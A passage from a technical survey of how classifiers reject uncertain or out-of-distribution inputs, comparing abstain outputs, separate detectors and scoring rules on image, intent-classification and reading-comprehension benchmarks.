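Sharing a network mainly helps the discriminator. When the researchers paired the separate plain classifier with the discriminator from the shared network, the figures were 16.0% and 33.4%, almost the same as for the shared network alone. Training the shared network to classify images apparently gives the discriminator features that also help it recognise unfamiliar ones.

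The shared classifier changed too, although outliers have no direct effect on its class logits. Its softmax response accepted an average of 33% of outliers over five CIFAR-10 runs, compared with 53% in the plain classifier's single run. The discriminator's gradients must have caused this change through the shared layers.

Sharing can also help when labels are scarce, because the discriminator can use unlabelled images from the known classes. In one test, only a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images had labels. The shared network was 86.7% accurate, compared with 72.5% for a network trained with Outlier Exposure, which used only the labelled images. The test didn't include a plain classifier, so part of the 14-point gap may come from Outlier Exposure lowering accuracy when there are few labelled images.

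### The original background-class study

Thulasidasan, Thapa and colleagues (2021), in *An Effective Baseline for Robustness to Distributional Shift*, set out to show that one extra class can cover everything unfamiliar, which earlier researchers had doubted. They added 100,000 Tiny Images to the CIFAR training sets under the label K+1, trained with ordinary cross-entropy and put a threshold on the abstain output.

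Outliers count as the positives, so the false positive rate is the share of known images that the system wrongly rejects when it catches 95% of the outliers. With CIFAR-10 as the known images and house numbers as the outliers, that share fell from 24.6% with softmax response to 1.8% with the background class. With CIFAR-100 as the known images and the same outliers, it fell from 55.3% to 40.4%, with a standard deviation of eight points over five runs. A system that rejects 40% of its known images can't have a net accuracy above 60%, even if it labels all the others correctly.

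The paper reports no known-class accuracy. It reports a large advantage over Outlier Exposure, but it took the Outlier Exposure figures from an earlier paper with its own training procedure. Bitterwolf and colleagues used the same type of network and training schedule for both methods in their Tiny Images experiments, and the two accepted nearly the same share of outliers on CIFAR-100, 34.8% and 34.9%. The large advantage therefore probably came from other differences in training.

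The method also failed on some text. Thulasidasan and colleagues trained a film-review classifier using Wikipedia passages as outliers, then tested it against image captions. To reject 95% of the captions, it also had to reject 71% of the reviews, compared with 33% for Outlier Exposure.

### Mining for hard outliers

Most outliers in a large collection are easy to reject, and easy outliers hardly train the network. With a background class, the gradient that raises the reject logit on an outlier has magnitude 1 − p_r, where p_r is the predicted probability of the reject class. This magnitude falls from 0.5 when p_r is 0.5 to 0.01 when p_r is 0.99. *ATOM* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2020) therefore selects outliers that are hard for the network to reject.

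Before each epoch, ATOM draws 400,000 outliers and sorts them by p_r, the probability of the reject class, starting with those that look most like known images. It skips some at the start of the list and trains on the next 100,000. On validation data, skipping 50,000 worked best for CIFAR-10 and skipping 200,000 worked best for CIFAR-100. Skipping may help because some of the hardest "outliers" show one of the known classes. ATOM also makes small pixel changes to half of each batch of outliers so that they look as much like known images as possible. It takes the class label from the K class outputs alone.

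ATOM accepted 1.7% of ordinary outliers with a CIFAR-10 network and 32.3% with a CIFAR-100 network, while Outlier Exposure accepted 3.7% and 49.2%. The difference was much greater when an attacker altered the test outliers. On CIFAR-10, ATOM then accepted 20.6% of them and Outlier Exposure accepted 99.9%.

Chen and colleagues say that the method preserves accuracy on the known classes. When Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the published networks, ATOM was 95.20% accurate on CIFAR-10 and 75.06% on CIFAR-100. The version that mines outliers without altering them scored 95.42% and 74.88%. Plain classifiers in the same comparison scored 94.84% and 75.96%, but they had a different architecture, so differences of less than a point are weak evidence of how mining affects accuracy. ATOM remained weak on near outliers, and its CIFAR-100 version accepted 90% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 82% for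 a plain classifier with softmax response. ATOM's rejection score, like s₁, does not use the class probabilities.

### Rejecting errors and outliers together

In use, a system should decline both outliers and known inputs that it would mislabel. Let a be the cost of a wrong label, b the cost of answering an outlier and c the cost of rejecting a known input. Let ρ be the density of input x among outliers divided by its density among known inputs. Comparing the expected cost of answering with that of rejecting gives the rule that *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* proves to be optimal. Reject when

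a × (1 − maxₖ ηₖ) + b × ρ > c.

The costs here also take account of how common outliers are. Without outliers, this is Chow's rule. With a = 0.5, b = 0.3 and c = 0.2, consider two inputs:

| Top class probability | ρ | Left-hand side | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.325 | Reject |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.165 | Answer |

No single threshold on the top class probability can reject the input with the higher probability and accept the one with the lower.

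A classifier can even be more confident about a likely outlier than about a likely member of a known class. Suppose the known classes are cat and dog, and foxes appear only in use. One picture has true probabilities of 0.3 for cat, 0.1 for dog and 0.6 for fox. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs leaves out the fox and gives cat a probability of 0.3/0.4, or 0.75. Another picture has probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so its cat probability becomes 0.6/0.9, or about 0.67. Softmax response therefore rejects the second picture before the first, although the first is probably a fox. The plug-in paper proves that such failures can be arbitrarily bad in the worst case, but in the experiments above, softmax response on a plain classifier was one of the better scores for near outliers.

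Xia and Bouganis (2022) show in *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* that a score that detects outliers better may still make the whole system worse. They compared softmax response with the energy score on a network trained on 200 ImageNet classes, using photographs of plants as outliers. The energy score separated known images from outliers better, but only because it gave higher scores to known images that the network had mislabelled. It was no better at separating outliers from correctly labelled images, and it was worse at detecting mislabelled images.

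### Two ways to combine two scores

Xia and Bouganis keep softmax response, m, as the main score and use a second score, S, to correct it:

−(1 − m) × (1 + exp(−(S − μ + 3σ)/σ))

S is computed from the network's features and should be lower for outliers, as the total size of the features often is. Its mean and standard deviation on known data are μ and σ. For a typical known input, S is close to μ and the second factor is 1.05, so the ranking is almost the same as that of softmax response. If S is 5σ below μ, the factor is 8.4, so an input with m = 0.9 gets the same score as a typical input with m = 0.2.

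The method, SIRC, matched or beat softmax response across many outlier sets and several convolutional networks. But multiplication has little effect when the classifier is very confident and wrong. If m is 0.999, the same factor of 8.4 lowers the score only to that of a typical input with m = 0.992, and the system will probably answer.

The optimal rule adds its two terms, so a large ρ can cause a rejection at any level of confidence. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* estimates maxₖ ηₖ and ρ separately and inserts both into the rule. If training uses equal numbers of known inputs and outliers, ρ can be computed as (1 − P(in))/P(in) from a discriminator or as p_r/(1 − p_r) from a background class.

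The outliers used for training can include some inputs from known classes. For example, a designer could collect unlabelled inputs from a system in use, with a share w belonging to known classes. A discriminator trained on this mixture learns w + (1 − w)ρ instead of ρ. On inputs that certainly belong to known classes, ρ is close to zero, so the average output there is an estimate of w. The designer can then calculate ρ for other inputs from w and the discriminator's output.

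The paper also gives a loss for an abstain output that makes the decision by itself. Known examples have the same two weighted targets as in the loss of Mao and colleagues, their own class and the abstain output. Outliers have only the abstain output as a target, with weight b. At the optimum, the abstain output is the largest when

1 − c + bρ ≥ maxₖ ηₖ,

which is the optimal rule for a = 1. The term bρ raises the abstain output exactly where the system should be more cautious.

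The experiments used CIFAR-100 networks and test sets that were half outliers. An accepted outlier counted as three times as bad as a wrong label. The table gives the area under the joint risk-coverage curve, averaged over the test sets (lower is better). In the first column, the training outliers were a general collection of images, and in the second they came from the same source as the test outliers.

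| Method | General outliers | Same source |
|---|---|---|
| Plain, softmax response | 0.344 | 0.311 |
| Background class | 0.265 | 0.236 |
| Discriminator, head's score only | 0.267 | 0.231 |
| Discriminator, plug-in rule | 0.255 | 0.213 |
| Plain, plug-in rule with feature size | 0.254 | 0.232 |

The background class and the discriminator again did about equally well, and adding class confidence to the discriminator through the plug-in rule improved on the discriminator alone. The method in the last row was trained without outliers, but it did as well as the best outlier-trained method when the training outliers were of a different kind from the test outliers.

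However, the plug-in rule is sensitive to the scale of its second score, and feature size may not have the right scale because it isn't an estimate of a density ratio. On ImageNet, the version in the last row did worse than softmax response on all eight outlier sets. A version that measured the part of the features outside their usual subspace did better on five of the eight.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

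*From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) uses two thresholds instead of a combined score, so the system answers only if an outlier score and a confidence score both pass. With the costs used above, an input with a top class probability of 0.7 and ρ = 0.3 might pass both, since the two terms are 0.15 and 0.09. But the optimal rule would reject it, because the terms sum to 0.24.

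Their measure is the harmonic mean of accuracy on answered inputs, with accepted outliers counted as errors, and net accuracy on the known classes, taken at the best pair of thresholds. Two scores can never do worse than one on this measure, because the search can set either threshold too low to have any effect. The search also uses the test data to choose the thresholds, so some of the reported gain would disappear in use. The size of the gain is still informative. The gain was clear for far outliers and marginal for near ones, consistent with the earlier results.

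One of their examples shows why separate tests can mislead. They trained two CIFAR-100 networks, one normally and one with CutMix, which pastes part of one training image into another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as outliers, but its softmax response was worse at ranking its mistakes, and the network scored worse than the normally trained one on the joint measure.

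*Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) tested a background class on a much larger model, the seven-billion-parameter language model Llama-2. The model sorted text into two known classes and an outlier class, which it learned from artificially generated examples. In a test of selective classification, it removed 60% of the outliers, while the energy score hardly reduced the risk. Neither this study nor that of Li and colleagues compares a background class with a discriminator. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that the two designs perform alike, but they compared them only on fairly small image classifiers, the largest of which was a ResNet-50 with nine classes.

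## Rejecting unknown classes without outlier examples

A network trained on outliers learns to reject the kinds in its training set but often misses others. In the open-set problem, inputs may come from classes the network has never seen, and no examples of those classes are available for training.

Researchers simulate unknown classes by leaving some classes of a labelled dataset out of training. In the usual CIFAR-10 test, the classifier trains on six of the ten classes, and the other four are the unknowns. CIFAR+10 and CIFAR+50 use four CIFAR-10 classes for training and take 10 or 50 unknown classes from CIFAR-100. Tiny ImageNet, a set of reduced-size photographs in 200 classes, is split into 20 known and 180 unknown classes. Researchers average the results over five choices of known classes.

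### OpenMax

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) adds an abstain output to a trained network without further training. The method, OpenMax, compares all of an input's logits with the logits typical of each class. A photograph of a hammerhead shark usually gets fairly high logits for other sharks, whales and large fish, so an image with a high logit only for hammerhead may belong to an unknown class.

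For each class, OpenMax averages the logits of the training images that the network labels correctly, then measures each image's distance from that average. It fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances (20 per class in the main experiments). For a new input, the curve gives Fₖ, an estimate of the probability that the input lies too far from class k's average to belong to it.

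OpenMax then moves score from the known classes to the abstain output. It adjusts only the α classes with the largest logits, usually ten. The class in rank i loses the share

sᵢ = Fᵢ × (α − i)/α

of its logit, and the abstain output receives everything removed:

z_r = Σ sᵢzᵢ

The system then applies a softmax over all K+1 logits. It rejects the input if the abstain output is the largest or if the largest probability is below a threshold.

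Suppose the three largest logits are 10, 4 and 2, the rest are zero, and F is 0.8 for all three classes. With α = 10, the three logits fall by 72%, 64% and 56%, to 2.8, 1.44 and 0.88. The abstain output gets 10.88, so the system rejects the input. With F at 0.2, the top logit would still be 8.2 and the abstain output would get only 2.72.

One weakness is that the amount moved depends on the absolute level of the logits, which ordinary training doesn't fix.

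Bendale and Boult tested a ready-made ImageNet network on 50,000 images of known classes, 15,000 of unseen classes and 15,000 "fooling" images, artificial patterns designed to get a confident label. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than softmax response did at its best threshold. Some of that gain came from OpenMax being very good at rejecting the fooling images, which most users would never encounter. Bendale and Boult acknowledge that OpenMax is unlikely to reject an unknown class that closely resembles a known one. They also suggest tuning its settings on a sample of open-set images, so the method doesn't entirely avoid outlier examples.

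OpenMax can change labels as well as reject inputs, because the leading class may lose more of its logit than the runner-up does. *Large-Scale Evaluation of Open-Set Image Classification Techniques* (Bisgin, Palechor and colleagues, 2024) applied OpenMax to nine ImageNet networks. Known-class accuracy changed by between −2.1 and +1.1 percentage points, with no consistent direction. False rejections are a larger problem. When Bendale and Boult fitted the Weibull curve to more than 20 distances per class, OpenMax rejected more unknown images but also more known ones.

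### Manufacturing the missing examples

Another approach is to make artificial outliers and train the abstain output on them as a background class. In *Generative OpenMax for Multi-Class Open Set Classification*, Ge, Demyanov and colleagues (2017) use a generator, a network that turns random noise and a class code into an image. The code for a class is a list with a 1 in that class's position and zeros elsewhere. After training the generator on the known classes, they feed it mixed codes, such as 0.6 for one digit and 0.4 for another.

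Some of these images still look like known classes, so the method, called G-OpenMax, runs them through the original classifier and discards any image that the classifier assigns to the class with the largest weight in the mixture. It labels the remaining images K+1, trains a new network on all K+1 classes, and then applies OpenMax's correction. The filter is crude because it keeps any image that the classifier assigns to the second class in the mixture, even if the image is a good picture of that class.

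G-OpenMax's generator, trained on the digits 2 to 7, produced some shapes resembling 8 and 9. On handwritten digits and symbols, G-OpenMax was nearly ten percentage points more accurate than OpenMax on unknown classes. Ge and colleagues found no obvious improvement on natural photographs, where the generator blended classes into unrealistic objects or produced images of just one class.

*Open Set Learning with Counterfactual Images* (Neal, Olson and colleagues, 2018) also uses a generator, but searches for images that are close to real training examples but belong to none of the known classes. The classifier then trains on these "counterfactual" images as examples of the extra class.

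PROSER, from Zhou, Ye and Zhan (2021), in *Learning Placeholders for Open-Set Recognition*, needs no generator. It adds an abstain output to a trained classifier and continues training. For a known image of class y, the loss is

−log p_y − β log(p_r / (1 − p_y)),

where β is a constant weight. The first term is ordinary cross-entropy over K+1 outputs. The second removes the correct class from the softmax and rewards the abstain output for winning among the rest. The abstain output therefore learns to come second on every known image, behind the correct class and ahead of all the wrong ones. For an image of an unknown class, every known class is wrong, so the abstain output should come first.

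This lets the abstain output learn from known images alone. Suppose the class logits are 2, 1 and 0, the abstain logit is 1.5, and the first class is correct. Cross-entropy then pushes the abstain logit down with a gradient of magnitude 0.29, and the second term, with β = 1, pushes it up with one of 0.45.

PROSER also makes artificial outliers inside the network. It takes the features of two images from different classes at a middle layer and mixes them:

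h = λhᵢ + (1 − λ)hⱼ

Zhou and colleagues mix features from two known classes, using a random number λ between 0 and 1 to set the proportions. They pass the mixture through the remaining layers with "reject" as its target. They mix features instead of pixels because a mixture of pixels may resemble a third known class. They use half of each batch to compute the first loss and the other half to make the mixtures. Finally, they add a constant to the reject logit so that the system accepts 95% of held-out known images.

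The method can also use several abstain outputs and take the largest of their logits. On CIFAR-100, the extra outputs and the mixtures both improved results.

The mixtures lie between known classes, as ambiguous inputs do, but an unknown class may lie somewhere else. If λ is close to 0 or 1, the mixture is also almost an ordinary known image with the wrong target. Even so, PROSER barely lowered known-class accuracy, which went from 96.5% to 96.4% on SVHN, from 92.8% to 92.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 52.2% to 52.1% on Tiny ImageNet.

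Zhou and colleagues report these AUROC figures, in percent, for telling known classes from unknown ones:

| Test | Softmax response | OpenMax | G-OpenMax | Counterfactual images | PROSER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 88.6 | 89.4 | 89.6 | 91.0 | 94.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 67.7 | 69.5 | 67.5 | 69.9 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR+10 | 81.6 | 81.7 | 82.7 | 83.8 | 96.0 |
| CIFAR+50 | 80.5 | 79.6 | 81.9 | 82.7 | 95.3 |
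| Tiny ImageNet | 57.7 | 57.6 | 58.0 | 58.6 | 69.3 |

In the table, OpenMax and the two generator methods barely improve on softmax response, while PROSER appears to be far ahead. However, Zhou and colleagues ran new experiments only for PROSER and copied the other results from earlier papers, so the table compares training procedures as well as methods of rejection.

A separate rejection head can learn from artificial outliers too. *OpenGAN* (2021) trains a discriminator on the features of a K-way classifier, using both generated examples and some real outliers. It reports that a discriminator trained only on real outliers overfits to them, and that using the classifier's features instead of raw images was its most important change. If the classifier stays fixed, this design can't affect known-class accuracy.

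### Is a good classifier enough?

Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, asked how much of the reported progress came from better classifiers. They trained the usual small network on the standard benchmarks, using softmax response and two versions of ARPL, a leading open-set method. Across methods and datasets, the correlation between known-class accuracy and AUROC was 0.95.

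That figure is inflated because some datasets are harder than others. Digits are easy to classify and to tell from unknown digits, while Tiny ImageNet is hard on both counts, so the differences between datasets would produce a strong correlation on their own. The ImageNet results are better evidence because every network there has the same known classes. Across different types of network, the correlation was 0.63 when the unknown classes were very different from the known ones and 0.88 when they were similar. Among networks of one type, ResNets, it was at least 0.99 in both cases.

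The most direct evidence comes from retraining. Vaze and colleagues trained the plain classifier for longer, with more varied image augmentation, a better learning-rate schedule and label smoothing. They also tried the largest logit as the score in place of the largest probability. To be fair to the special methods, they retrained two of them with the same improvements. The results, again AUROC in percent, were:

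| Retrained method | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR+10 | CIFAR+50 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, softmax response | 96.0 | 90.1 | 95.6 | 94.0 | 82.7 |
| Plain, largest logit | 97.1 | 93.6 | 97.9 | 96.5 | 83.0 |
| Counterfactual images | 89.9 | 87.2 | 91.1 | 90.3 | 62.6 |
| ARPL with generated examples | 96.8 | 93.9 | 98.1 | 96.7 | 82.5 |

Training improvements raised softmax response on Tiny ImageNet from 57.7% to 82.7% without a new rejection method. Scoring by the largest logit beat PROSER's published figures on all five tests, but nobody retrained PROSER with the same improvements, which might have helped it too.

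The extra class trained on counterfactual images did worse than softmax response on a plain classifier in every column. ARPL, which learns a point in feature space to represent what each class is not, performed about as well as the largest logit. Their averages differed by 0.03 percentage points when a sixth test, on MNIST digits, was included.

Vaze and colleagues use calibration to explain why higher accuracy on known classes should help a classifier detect unknown ones. With unlimited data, training with cross-entropy makes a classifier's confidence match its chance of being right. A more accurate network is probably closer to that ideal, so its low confidence should be a better sign of an unknown class. But calibration concerns only inputs from the known classes, and even a perfect classifier of cats and dogs can be confident about a fox. The argument is therefore more convincing for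 detecting mistakes than for detecting unknown classes.

A simpler explanation for the largest logit's advantage is that inputs from unknown classes tend to produce smaller features and therefore smaller logits. The largest logit preserves this difference in overall level, which softmax discards. For K classes, the largest logit is also within log K of L, the log-sum-exp of the class logits. Thresholding it in the plain classifier, as in these tests, is therefore nearly the same as using an abstain output with a constant logit, which needs no training.

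Vaze and colleagues also built harder tests, the Semantic Shift Benchmark, in which, for example, the known and unknown classes are all bird species. They used labelled attributes such as bill shape to sort the unknown species by similarity to the known ones. Scoring by the largest logit gave an AUROC of 88.3% for dissimilar birds and 79.3% for similar ones, while ARPL scored 83.5% and 75.5%. On ImageNet, ARPL was ahead by about a point. Similarity affected AUROC much more than the number of unknown classes did. Choosing similar ImageNet classes lowered AUROC by five or six points, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 randomly chosen unknown classes lowered it by about 0.6 points.

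### Objections and later tests

Bisgin and colleagues "vigorously discourage" using AUROC for open-set classification because it does not measure whether accepted inputs are labeled correctly. They instead fix the share of unknown images the system accepts and measure net accuracy on the known ones.

The experiments used ResNet-50 networks on parts of ImageNet. In the easy test, the known classes are dog breeds and the unknown ones are things such as vehicles and food. In the hard test, known and unknown classes come from the same broad categories. The table shows results, in percent, for networks whose original training used no outliers. Net accuracy is measured at a threshold that accepts 10% of unknown images.

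| Method | Easy: known-class accuracy | Easy: AUROC | Easy: net accuracy | Hard: known-class accuracy | Hard: AUROC | Hard: net accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax response | 67.8 | 88.1 | 55.0 | 77.7 | 80.1 | 54.0 |
| Largest logit | 67.8 | 96.9 | 65.6 | 77.7 | 83.6 | 51.9 |
| OpenMax | 69.0 | 92.0 | 61.6 | 77.4 | 81.0 | 54.6 |
| PROSER | 68.2 | 88.0 | 58.5 | 75.6 | 79.5 | 51.8 |

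In the hard test, the largest logit has the best AUROC but a lower net accuracy than softmax response. AUROC gives credit for accepting any known image, even one the classifier mislabels. Softmax response is better at rejecting images the classifier mislabels, so more of the images it accepts have the right label.

The ranking also depends on how many unknown images the system may accept. When the limit is 1% in the easy test, net accuracy is 55.4% with OpenMax, 50.3% with the largest logit and 31.9% with softmax response, even though the largest logit has a higher AUROC than OpenMax.

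In the hard test, Bisgin and colleagues found that no method offered a reasonable improvement over softmax response, even when trained on real outliers. PROSER also lowered known-class accuracy by 2.1 points in that test, much more than Zhou and colleagues had found on smaller datasets, although this was a reimplementation with mostly default settings. Both PROSER and OpenMax benefited from some tuning on outlier images.

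These results weaken the case for using the largest logit more than the case for training a good classifier, but the link between accuracy and detecting unknown classes also has limits. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2026), Krumpl and colleagues tested 56 ResNet-50 networks, all trained on ImageNet but with different recipes. Average AUROC rose with accuracy at first, then fell slightly for recipes that gain accuracy through strong regularization, such as blending training images or pasting parts of one into another. Vaze and colleagues had also found a vision transformer that did not follow the trend, but its earlier training had included some of the "unknown" classes.

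### Does training for ambiguity help with novelty?

The ideal reserve under the gambler's loss depends only on the class probabilities, so in theory the abstain output should reject a novel input only if it also looks ambiguous. The random-pixel test described earlier gave little reason to expect better in practice.

*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* trained convolutional networks with the Deep Gamblers loss, with the hints of DeVries and Taylor, or with ordinary cross-entropy plus a ConfidNet head. The known classes came from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and Tiny ImageNet. The outliers came from six collections of scenes, textures and house numbers. The study sorted these into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the known classes in the features of CLIP, a network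 trained on images and text.

On each network, the study compared up to 22 scores, including the confidence that the network had learned through its special training. For each kind of shift, it identified the group of leading scores whose average ranks did not differ significantly. The pattern was broadly the same for all three training methods:

| Task | Scores that led most often |
|---|---|
| Finding mislabelled known images | Softmax response, similar probability scores, learned confidence |
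| Near outliers | Largest logit, free energy |
| Middle outliers | Free energy, scores based on angles or distances in feature space |
| Far outliers | Scores based on angles or distances in feature space |

Learned confidence was among the best scores for the task its loss trains it to do, but it was not among the scores that led most often on outliers. For the Deep Gamblers networks, this means that the abstain output worked well for known images the classifier might mislabel, but other scores on the same network were better at detecting outliers. The study compared outliers only with correctly labelled known images, so a score's ability to find mistakes did not improve its outlier results.

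A designer who wants both abilities may also need different training settings for each. On the 20-class version of CIFAR-100, the best payoff in validation on known images was 3 for the abstain output and 20, the highest the method allows, for the largest logit.

These rankings compare scores on the same network, so they don't show whether training with an abstain output makes the features better or worse for recognising novelty. The near outliers are also an easier test than hidden classes from the same collection, because they come from other collections with different subjects and styles.

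The best score also changed with the type of network. On vision transformers pretrained on other data, probability scores were again best for mislabelled images. But the best scores for outliers were often those that measure how poorly an input's features can be reconstructed from a few main directions in feature space.

Without outlier examples, a designer can't test all these scores and pick the best. The study therefore tried to predict good ones from the geometry of the training features, such as how tightly each class clusters and how closely the class averages line up with the last layer's weights. A predictor fitted on one type of convolutional network produced a shortlist of about eight scores for each network of another type. Using the best score on each shortlist reduced the average shortfall from the ideal choice by 55% on near outliers and 80% on far ones, compared with always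 using the best single score. These figures overstate the predictor's benefit, because the designer would still have to find out which score on the shortlist is best. Random shortlists of the same size did worse than the predictor's on these networks, but about as well on ImageNet networks and vision transformers.

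## Abstain outputs and separate detectors in text models

The most direct comparison of the designs in text comes from work on digital assistants, which sort each query into one of a fixed list of intents. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, tested an abstain output, a confidence threshold and a separate detector on the same queries. Their dataset, CLINC150, has 150 intents, such as transferring money or asking for a joke, with 100 training queries and 30 test queries for each. It also has 1,200 out-of-scope queries, such as "how are my sports teams doing", including 1,000 for testing. These are near outliers, similar in style and often in topic to the known queries.

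### Out-of-scope requests

The abstain output is a 151st intent, trained as a background class. The threshold applies to softmax response and was chosen on validation data that included 100 out-of-scope queries. The separate detector is a classifier that decides whether a query is in scope before another classifier picks the intent.

The table gives in-scope accuracy and out-of-scope recall (the share of out-of-scope queries caught) as percentages. BERT is a pretrained language model, MLP is a small network that takes ready-made sentence features as input, and CNN is a convolutional network.

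| Method | Out-of-scope training queries | BERT: accuracy, recall | MLP: accuracy, recall | CNN: accuracy, recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain output | 100 | 96.9, 40.3 | 93.5, 47.4 | 91.2, 18.9 |
| Threshold | 0 | 96.2, 52.3 | 93.4, 49.1 | 90.9, 30.9 |
| Abstain output | 250 | 96.7, 59.2 | 94.1, 53.9 | 91.0, 34.2 |
| Detector, fewer in-scope queries | 250 | 94.4, 46.5 | 90.1, 52.8 | 89.8, 25.6 |
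| Detector, added Wikipedia text | 250 | 96.0, 40.4 | 92.9, 32.4 | 90.1, 39.7 |

In-scope accuracy here is evidently net accuracy, which counts rejected known queries as errors, since a detector placed in front of an intent classifier can lower it only by rejecting known queries. With 100 out-of-scope training queries, BERT's abstain output rejected 120 fewer of the 1,000 out-of-scope test queries than the threshold did, but answered about 32 more of the 4,500 known queries correctly. With 250 out-of-scope training queries, the abstain output beat the threshold on both measures for all three models.

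Much of the abstain output's weakness probably comes from the small share of out-of-scope queries in the training set. They made up 100 of 15,100 training examples but 1,000 of 5,500 test examples. An output that matched the training proportions would understate the odds of an out-of-scope query in the test set by a factor of 33, so its logit would be 3.5 too low. With 250 out-of-scope training queries, it would be 2.6 too low. Adding a constant to the logit could correct this without any new examples. Consistent with this explanation, halving the number of in-scope training queries raised the abstain output's recall for all seven systems that Larson and colleagues tested.

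The detector's results are harder to interpret. To balance its two classes, the researchers either trained it on only 1,000 of the 15,000 in-scope queries or added 14,750 Wikipedia sentences to the out-of-scope examples. Training on fewer in-scope queries lowered in-scope accuracy for every model. Adding Wikipedia sentences lowered recall for BERT and MLP, the two most accurate classifiers, probably because encyclopedia prose is too easy to tell from a request to an assistant. These tests show that a detector is hard to train on few outliers, but they don't show how a rejection head on the intent classifier's own features would perform.

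CLINC150 is still used, for example in *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026), but many later studies set a different task. *Discriminative Nearest Neighbor Few-Shot Intent Detection by Transferring Natural Language Inference* (2020) excludes the out-of-scope queries from training, and *Improved Out-of-Scope Intent Classification with Dual Encoding and Threshold-based Re-Classification* (2024) moves all 1,200 into the test set. An abstain output has no labelled outliers to learn from in either study, so neither can show whether stronger language models change the 2019 comparison.

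### Questions with no answer

A reading-comprehension system that copies its answer from a passage is a kind of classifier whose classes are all the possible spans of text in the passage. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) added over 50,000 unanswerable questions to an existing collection to make SQuAD 2.0. Crowd workers wrote the questions to look answerable. For example, one passage calls southern California the third most populated megalopolis, after the Great Lakes and the Northeast, and the question asks for the second and third most populated after southern California. A strong system's F1, which measures word overlap with the right answer, was 86% on the old collection and 66% on the new one.

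The usual abstain output is the position of a special marker at the beginning of the input. The network gives each position in the text a start score and an end score, and it is trained to pick the marker as both start and end when a question is unanswerable. At test time, the system adds the marker's two scores and declines to answer if the total exceeds the best span's by more than a threshold chosen on development data.

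Some earlier systems instead put a single no-answer score, z, in one softmax with the scores of all spans. This is an ordinary abstain output, except that the number of classes grows with the passage. A 100-word passage has 10,000 pairs of start and end positions. If every pair scored zero, the log-sum-exp of the class scores, L, would be 9.2, compared with 10.6 for a 200-word passage. The network therefore has to adjust z for passage length to keep the same reject probability.

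Hu, Wei and colleagues (2018) argue in *Read + Verify* that the shared softmax causes a conflict, because overconfidence in a span lowers the no-answer probability. They added a sigmoid loss on the no-answer score z alone, as one would train a separate head. A second added loss trains another set of span scores without a no-answer option, using plausible wrong answers as targets when a question has no right one. The table gives results in percent, where detection accuracy is the share of questions correctly judged answerable or unanswerable.

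| Training | F1, answerable questions | F1, all questions | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared softmax | 80.9 | 67.5 | 71.4 |
| With span loss | 81.4 | 66.1 | 69.8 |
| With sigmoid loss | 80.4 | 68.6 | 72.8 |
| With both | 81.6 | 69.1 | 73.1 |

Hu and colleagues point to a 3.3-point drop in detection accuracy when they remove the sigmoid loss from the full system, but part of that drop comes from the span loss, which harms detection when used alone. Compared with the plain shared softmax, the sigmoid loss improved detection by 1.4 points and slightly lowered F1 on answerable questions, so the conflict seems real but small.

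They got a larger gain from a separate verifier, a second network that reads the question beside the sentence containing the proposed answer. Its no-answer probability is averaged with the reader's. In percent of all development questions, the outcomes were:

| Outcome | Shared softmax | With both losses | With verifier too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, right answer | 27.8 | 27.0 | 30.3 |
| Answerable, wrong answer | 6.5 | 5.9 | 8.4 |
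| Answerable, declined | 15.7 | 17.0 | 11.3 |
| Unanswerable, declined | 37.3 | 39.9 | 38.2 |
| Unanswerable, answered | 12.7 | 10.2 | 11.8 |

About half the questions are answerable, so net accuracy was 56% with the shared softmax, 54% with the extra losses and 61% with the verifier. The verifier helped mainly by reducing false rejections. The full verifier, which included a pretrained language model that the reader model lacked, raised overall F1 from 69.1% to 71.5%. A version without the language model still raised it to 70.8%.

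*Retrospective Reader for Machine Reading Comprehension* (Zhang, Yang and Zhao, 2020) tests whether separate detectors still help when the reader is a strong pretrained model. It adds two kinds of detector to readers that already had a null position and a tuned threshold. One is an answerability head on the reader's own features, and the other is a separate network trained only to judge answerability. The table gives the percentage of questions handled exactly right, first for BERT and then for ALBERT, a stronger model.

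| System | BERT: all | BERT: answerable | BERT: unanswerable | ALBERT: all | ALBERT: answerable | ALBERT: unanswerable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null position only | 78.8 | 74.6 | 83.0 | 87.0 | 82.6 | 91.4 |
| With shared-feature head | 78.8 | 72.6 | 85.0 | 87.2 | 82.2 | 92.1 |
| With separate network | 79.1 | 73.4 | 84.8 | 87.4 | 82.4 | 92.4 |
| With both | 79.6 | 73.7 | 85.2 | 87.8 | 83.1 | 92.4 |

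For BERT, the shared-feature head gained two points on unanswerable questions and lost two on answerable ones. Changing the threshold on the null position might have had the same effect. The separate network helped a little more, but it doubles the size of the system. Two ordinary ALBERT readers combined got 87.6% right, which is more than one reader with the separate network and only 0.2 points (about 24 of 11,900 questions) less than the full system. Most of the benefit may therefore come from running a second network, regardless of what it is trained to do.

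### A token for "I don't know"

A generative language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each from a softmax over its vocabulary. Adding a reserved token to that vocabulary gives the model an abstain output. In *I Don't Know*, Cohen, Dobler and colleagues (2024) added such a token and continued training existing models on ordinary text, with no examples marked as unknown.

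Let p_y be the probability of the token that actually comes next and p_max the highest probability of any token. The target gives the reserved token a share

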